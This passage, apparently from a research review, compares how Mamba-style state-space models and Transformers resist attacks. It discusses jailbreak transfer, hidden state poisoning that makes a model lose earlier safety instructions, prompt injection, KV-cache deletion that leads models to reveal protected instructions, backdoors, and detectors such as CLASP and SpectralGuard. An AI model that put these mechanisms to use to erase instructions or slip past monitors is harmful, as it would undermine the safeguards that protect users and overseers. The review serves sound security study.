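Suppose a Transformer and a Mamba model have the same tokenizer and both use vectors of 4,096 numbers. If their coordinates are unrelated, a soft prompt or steering vector taken from one should have only about 1.6% of its original effect on the other, and in a random direction. The same should be true of two separately trained Transformers. In the linear example, translating the attack to $Q^{-1}\delta$ restores its full effect, so a fair test would first fit a map between the two models' coordinates.

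For text, let $T(x)$ be a score that is positive when the Transformer complies with prompt $x$ and negative when it refuses, and let $M(x)$ be the same for Mamba. On a jailbreak $x'$,

$$M(x') = T(x') + \big(M(x') - T(x')\big)$$

If $T(x') = 1$, the jailbreak transfers unless Mamba's score is at least 1 lower, and if $T(x') = 3$, it transfers unless Mamba's score is at least 3 lower. A stronger jailbreak can therefore transfer despite more disagreement between the models, and more similar models disagree less. This would explain why both strength and similarity predicted transfer in Angell and colleagues' study.

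The shared tokenizer only ensures that both models receive the same tokens. Transfer depends on how differently they process the jailbreak itself, which may not be clear from their behaviour on ordinary text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that tokens have largely the same nearest neighbours in Pythia and Mamba. If Angell and colleagues' result extends beyond Transformers, many jailbreaks should transfer between two such models, provided both have the same safety training.

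Jailbreaks that use persuasion or role-play should transfer relatively well between Transformers and Mamba, because they use ordinary language, on which the two architectures are most alike. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, role-play transfers between Transformers far more often than ciphers do. Nonsense suffixes should transfer less reliably, because training on ordinary text hardly determines how either model responds to them. Jailbreaks that depend on details from far back in a long prompt should transfer worst from a Transformer to Mamba, since Mamba may no longer have those details in a usable form. The attack would then fail because Mamba can't follow the instructions, not because it is safer.

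### Direct comparisons of Mamba and Transformers

No published study appears to build a jailbreak on a Transformer and run it on a recurrent model with matching training, or the reverse. Le Mercier and colleagues came closest by running the same phrases on Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, but those phrases target Mamba's recurrent memory rather than trying to get past a refusal.

In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared architectures using fixed prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They tested nine models in three groups. The first group was five models trained on the Pile: Mamba, Mamba-2, Pythia, a more modern Transformer called Transformer++, and a hybrid. The second was Falcon and Falcon-Mamba. The third was Llama-3.2-3B and Llamba-3B, a Mamba-2 model distilled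 from a Llama Transformer.

The researchers ran every prompt 25 times on each model and estimated success rates with 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true rate with 90% probability under their statistical model. They also grouped prompts with similar meanings so that many versions of one question would not dominate the result.

The results varied by attack:

- **Terminal control codes.** Some prompts try to make a model output codes that can disrupt other software. Mamba and Mamba-2 seemed slightly more vulnerable than the other models trained on the Pile, though the evidence for Mamba-2 was less clear. Falcon-Mamba was more vulnerable than Falcon.
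- **Endless repetition.** A request to repeat a word forever can make a model drift into other text, including its training data. Transformers were generally more vulnerable, and Llamba was more robust than Llama-3.2-3B.
- **Hidden instructions.** These prompts place a new instruction inside a text for translation. Transformers were generally more robust.
- **Invented software packages.** These prompts ask for code and count references to packages that do not exist. Transformers were again generally more robust.

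Transformer++ was an exception in several of these comparisons. It resisted the repetition attack better than other Transformers but was more vulnerable to the last two attacks. Transformer++ and Pythia are both Transformers trained on the Pile, so a similar difference between Pythia and Mamba need not come from architecture.

Llewellyn and colleagues also compared the models by mathematical ability. Among models of middling ability, Llamba was much more robust to the control-code and repetition attacks but less robust to the invented-package attack. Its difference from Llama-3.2-3B is interesting because distillation should make the two models behave alike. But Llamba was also trained differently, so the difference can't be attributed to recurrence alone.

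The four attacks provide little evidence about jailbreaks, because the models in the first two groups are base models, which have no safety training to overcome. For example, Zou and colleagues' suffixes succeeded nearly every time on Pythia-12B, but so did simply asking the model to begin its answer with agreement. Some of Garak's tests also partly measure ability, since a model that is bad at programming will probably invent more packages.

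Similar average success rates would not establish transfer either, because the models could fail on different prompts. One could apply Angell and colleagues' measure to the 25 runs per prompt and check whether success on Pythia predicts success on Mamba as well as it predicts success on Transformer++. That would test whether the two architectures share weaknesses, though only for prompts that people wrote without either model in mind.

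To test transfer directly, researchers could give a Mamba model and two Transformers the same pretraining data and safety training, then build jailbreaks on one Transformer and run them on the other two models. If the jailbreaks succeeded about equally often on both, the change of architecture would offer no extra protection. If they succeeded much less often on Mamba, the researchers would also have to check that Mamba could follow equally complicated harmless prompts.

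## Weaknesses that come from a recurrent memory

Jailbreaks try to change what a model will output, and could in principle work on any architecture. A recurrent memory may also allow an attack in which a short text makes the model lose information from earlier in its input. An attacker could hide the text in a document, and the lost information could be a safety rule or the contents of an earlier document. Le Mercier and colleagues call this hidden state poisoning. They have fairly good evidence that it affects Mamba, but much weaker evidence that it affects hybrids.

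### How text can overwrite a recurrent state

Each token that a Mamba layer reads shrinks the old state and adds new content. If every token keeps half of the old state, six tokens leave $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6% of it. More generally, suppose that each token in an attack keeps at most a share $\rho$ of the state, and that the last token adds content of size $m$. The new content then outweighs an old state of size $\|h\|$ once the number of tokens $L$ satisfies

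$$L > \frac{\log(\|h\|/m)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

If the old state is 100 times as large as the new content, this takes 7 tokens at $\rho = 0.5$ and 44 tokens at $\rho = 0.9$.

Attention has no such step, because the keys and values of earlier tokens stay as they were. New tokens can only reduce the attention weight that earlier tokens receive. If the relevant position has 90% of the weight, adding six tokens that each get a hundredth as much weight as that position reduces its share to about 85%.

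Every token shrinks Mamba's state a little, so any long enough text satisfies the inequality. Satisfying it is therefore not enough for an attack, which needs tokens that shrink the state unusually fast in many layers at once. Even then, the information may not be fully erased, because a later layer could in principle amplify the remaining 1.6%.

Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token strings that almost completely determined the state of Mamba's first layer, whatever text came before. But most strings optimised for this effect damaged the model's answers less than ordinary phrases did. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough for a strong attack.

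### The dominance of recent input

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that a token's influence on the output of a state-space layer fades exponentially with distance. They tested the consequences on small images, which the models read as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and added random noise to the first or last 32 pixels. The table shows classification accuracy, where guessing gives 10%:

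| Model | No noise (%) | Noise at the start (%) | Noise at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| H3, an earlier state-space model | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 |

Adding noise to 3% of the pixels reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance, but only when those were the last pixels. The Transformer had the opposite weakness. H3 also has a recurrent state but lost far less accuracy than Mamba, so a recurrent state does not always make a model this fragile. The recurrent models also had to classify the image from a token after the last pixel, which favours recent input.

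Wang and colleagues argue that state-space language models should be especially vulnerable to jailbreaks at the end of a prompt, because the safety instructions usually come at the start. They did not test this on language models. They also suggest that safety training may not fix the problem. However, the theorem allows the state to fade very slowly. If 99.99% of it remains after each token, about 90% is left after 1,000 tokens.

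### Mamba's loss of retrieval

Le Mercier and colleagues tested language models directly. Each prompt contained the summary of a research paper, then an attack phrase, then six other summaries, and finally true-or-false questions about the first paper. They used seven short phrases in ordinary language. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means that every answer was right:

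| Model | Type | No attack | Average over seven phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | State-space | 0.242 | 0.091 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Mamba lost 62% of its retrieval skill on average, but it had little to begin with, so its accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%. Across all versions of the prompt, five of the seven phrases caused statistically significant losses of 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two had little effect.

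The damage may also be less permanent than the word "overwrite" implies. In one version of the test, the prompt ended with a reminder to remember the first paper, giving its title. With this reminder, Mamba scored 0.275 without an attack and an average of 0.165 with one, a loss of 40% instead of 62%. A reminder cannot restore information that has left the state completely. The title may have helped the model guess, but the improvement was larger under attack than without one, which suggests that some of the information was still in the state.

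Mamba-2 gave mixed results on the same phrases. Without an attack, it scored only 0.117 with the reminder. Four phrases lowered that score and three raised it, one of them to 0.267. Le Mercier and colleagues then searched for phrases that would work specifically on Mamba-2, and 37 of the 95 they tried reduced its accuracy to below 50%. Chance alone would produce about three such results. However, many of the 95 phrases were variations on one pattern, so the result is closer to one successful attack than to 37 separate ones.

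### Whether recurrence is the cause

Pythia, the matched control for Mamba, scored close to zero on retrieval even without an attack, so an attack could hardly lower its score. SmolLM3 scored well without an attack and almost as well under one, but it also had instruction training. If the questions were very easy for it, the attack may have lowered its confidence without changing its answers.

Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of similar size with instruction training. However, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and a Transformer of similar size on the same chat data for their steering experiments, and comparing such a pair would be a much fairer test. Another option is to compare Mamba with a Transformer that has no instruction training and scores about as well when there is no attack.

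The case that recurrence causes the weakness therefore depends partly on the mechanism. One finding rules out the simplest alternative, that Mamba merely obeys an instruction to forget. A phrase that told the model to discard the earlier text lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points, and a nearly identical phrase that said the text would be kept lowered it by 5.4. Both phrases were written to look like an answer from the model. That format might also signal that the previous topic is over, and a Transformer without instruction training could respond to it too.

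Le Mercier and colleagues also report that attacks do more damage when they produce larger activations in Mamba's middle layers. For the layer where this relationship is strongest, they give a correlation of −0.97 between the size of the layer's output and the model's score. But recalculating the correlation from the paper's published numbers gives between −0.1 and −0.4, depending on the version of the prompt.

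A single phrase causes most of the discrepancy. It produced the largest activations but did relatively little damage. An error in reading the model's output once cut the first letter off every answer to this phrase, so they were all marked wrong. The scores in the paper were corrected for this, but the correlation probably was not. With the reminder in the prompt, the correlation without this phrase is −0.94, so there may still be a real relationship. Changing the activations while keeping the text the same would test this directly.

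### Hybrid models

The seven phrases had almost no effect on Jamba, although most of its layers are recurrent. A likely reason is that Jamba uses its attention layers to retrieve earlier text. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two versions of RecurrentGemma, another hybrid, and asked the models to find a sentence in a long text. All three failed completely, even when they read the text twice. With only about 15% of its attention heads active, Jamba still found the sentence almost every time.

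Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. This is probably a little too strong, because *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports that a few recurrent heads still affect it. But if attention does most of the retrieval, an attack on the recurrent state can erase little of the information that retrieval needs. A retrieval test may then miss damage to the recurrent layers' other functions.

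The protection should also depend on how much of the context the attention covers. RecurrentGemma's attention layers cover only the last 2,048 tokens. Older information is available only through the recurrent state or through later tokens whose representations already include it, so RecurrentGemma may be more vulnerable in long texts than Jamba, whose attention covers the whole context.

One optimised string did reduce Jamba's score to zero, though three instruction-trained Transformers resisted it. The string contained a special end-of-text token, and Le Mercier and colleagues do not count it as clear evidence of state poisoning because such tokens can also disrupt attention. Their appendix also lists this token, used alone on Mamba, among the attacks that only seemed to work because of the error in reading answers, so Jamba's original answers are worth checking for the same problem.

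Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, scored 0.892 without an attack. It scored between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven phrases. The other phrase lowered its score to 0.683, which means its accuracy fell from about 95% to 84%. Le Mercier and colleagues did not search for phrases that target Nemotron, so its resistance to stronger attacks is unknown.

They consider prompt injection the best evidence that hybrids are vulnerable. In a prompt injection, text inside a document gives the model a new task. Placing a combination of phrases like those in the retrieval test before the injected task raised the success rate from 49% to 74% on Jamba and from 40% to 51% on Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it from 27% to 17% on Llama-3.3-70B.

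This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence. The success rate fell on the larger Llama because of one part of the combination, an instruction to ignore the earlier text, which seems to have made that model ignore the injected task as well. When the added text only imitated a finished answer, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, and fell slightly on the smaller Llama. By this measure, the added text affected the larger Llama about as much as Jamba, although the larger Llama has no recurrent state.

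### Transformers with a limited memory

A Transformer can also lose instructions if its memory is limited. To save space, some developers delete part of the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of doing this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The models got a set of instructions that began with a rule against revealing them. As the researchers deleted more of the cache, the models kept following the other instructions but increasingly broke this rule. With even more deletion, they revealed less again because they had lost the text they were supposed to protect.

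Several of the methods in this experiment use the attention each token receives to choose what to delete. An attacker's text might be able to influence that choice, although the experiment did not test such poisoning. The underlying weakness may therefore be a bounded memory whose contents depend on later input, and recurrence is only one way to build such a memory. The copying bound also applies to any memory of fixed size.

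### Errors that build up in the state

A state that fades quickly is easy to overwrite, but one that fades slowly has the opposite problem, because small errors in the input stay in it and add up. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, derive limits on this error. If an attacker changes each of $L$ inputs slightly and the output changes from $y$ to $y'$, then

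$$c_1\mu^2 \sum_{j=1}^{L} (C_jB_j)^2 \prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i^{\min}| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\|y'-y\|^2 \;\le\; c_2 M \sum_{j=1}^{L} (C_jB_j)^2 \prod_{i<j}|\lambda_i^{\max}|$$

Here $\mu$ is the average change to an input and $M$ is the limit on the mean square of that change. $B_j$ and $C_j$ control writing to the state and reading from it, $\lambda_i^{\min}$ and $\lambda_i^{\max}$ are the smallest and largest factors by which parts of the state shrink in one step, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If $C_jB_j$ is 1 and every factor is 0.9, the sum approaches 10 for a long input. If every factor is 0.99, it approaches 100, so a model that remembers ten times as long can also accumulate ten times as much squared error.

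Qi and colleagues conclude that state-space models with constant coefficients can benefit only a little from adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, because their error cannot fall below the lower bound. But training can change the coefficients and therefore the bound. The bound is also zero if the changes to the input average to zero.

For Mamba, they argue that the error could become almost infinite as the step size $\Delta$ approaches zero, because the formula for writing to the state divides by $\Delta$. This appears to be a mistake. The formula is

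$$\bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}\left(e^{\Delta A} - 1\right)\Delta B$$

and the term in brackets shrinks as fast as the divisor. With $A = -1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, $\bar{B}$ is about $0.00995B$, so it approaches zero instead of infinity.

Their experiments are more useful than the bounds. They trained five models on adversarial versions of small images, again as sequences of pixels. Mega is the only one with attention. These are the results with a standard form of adversarial training based on PGD:

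| Model | Normal images (%) | PGD attack, best point in training (%) | PGD attack, end of training (%) | AutoAttack, best point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 30.9 |
| DSS | 64.9 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 31.7 |
| S5 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 28.9 |
| Mamba | 58.7 | 36.0 | 35.1 | 33.1 |
| Mega | 72.5 | 40.5 | 30.7 | 25.8 |

Attention improved accuracy on normal images and, at first, on attacked ones. But Mega then overfitted. It got better at resisting attacks on its training images, while its accuracy on new attacked images fell by about ten points. Qi and colleagues write that Mega was the most robust model against both attacks, but it was the worst of the five under AutoAttack. With TRADES, another training method, it was the best under AutoAttack, at 37.5%. The benefit of attention therefore depends on how one trains and tests the model.

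Qi and colleagues suspected that attention helps mainly by rescaling the output of the recurrent layer, so they added a small component to DSS that only rescales. With TRADES, the model's accuracy rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on normal images and from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack, about the same as Mega's, with almost no overfitting. This is decent evidence that recurrent models can get much of the benefit of attention without using it. The experiment didn't include a pure Transformer, so it can't show whether recurrent models gain less from adversarial training than Transformers do.

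Forgetting can also protect a model against backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a particular pattern. *BadViM* (2025) cites evidence that ordinary backdoor attacks work poorly on Vision Mamba because the recurrent state gradually weakens an isolated pattern, though the paper's own attack, which targets the state, works better. *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that vision state-space models are about as robust to backdoors as vision Transformers, but less robust than similar networks without a state-space layer.

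### Defences

In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) propose a detector that scans documents before another model reads them. It runs the text through Mamba and uses the activations at each token to judge whether the token belongs to an attack. They tested it on 2,483 résumés with 15 attack phrases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it finds, was 99.3% for whole documents. F1 averaged 91.6% on kinds of phrases missing from the training data, and was 82.2% in the hardest case.

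These results would be worse in practice, because a third of the test documents contained an attack. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the others, so if only one résumé in 1,000 contained an attack, about four in five alarms would be false. Some common false alarms involved semicolons and the word "I". The researchers recommend that a person review every flagged résumé. They have not tested the detector against attackers who know about it.

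*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors how quickly the state fades, which is closer to the proposed mechanism. Small changes in this rate matter a lot. If a state keeps 98% of its content per token instead of 99%, it loses half of that content in 34 tokens instead of 69. Bonetto reports an F1 score of 0.96, or 0.84 against attackers who adapt to the monitor, and some success on a hybrid. These results come from a single researcher and need replication.

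Making the memory harder to overwrite may be better. Wang and colleagues fixed one part of Mamba's state so that it never fades and another so that it keeps nothing from earlier tokens. With this change, a four-layer model's accuracy at recalling values from a list of 256 pairs rose from 34% to 82%. They did not test the change against attacks, and new content could still interfere with the part that never fades. A simpler precaution is to repeat important instructions after any untrusted text, since the reminder helped Mamba.

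*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists further possible attacks, such as filling the state with random content until it loses something important, or planting a trigger that takes effect thousands of tokens later. Both are still hypotheses because the experiments are pending. In a completed pilot experiment, optimised changes to the state affected the output 156 times as much as random ones, but the attacker had to alter the state directly, which someone who can only supply text cannot do.
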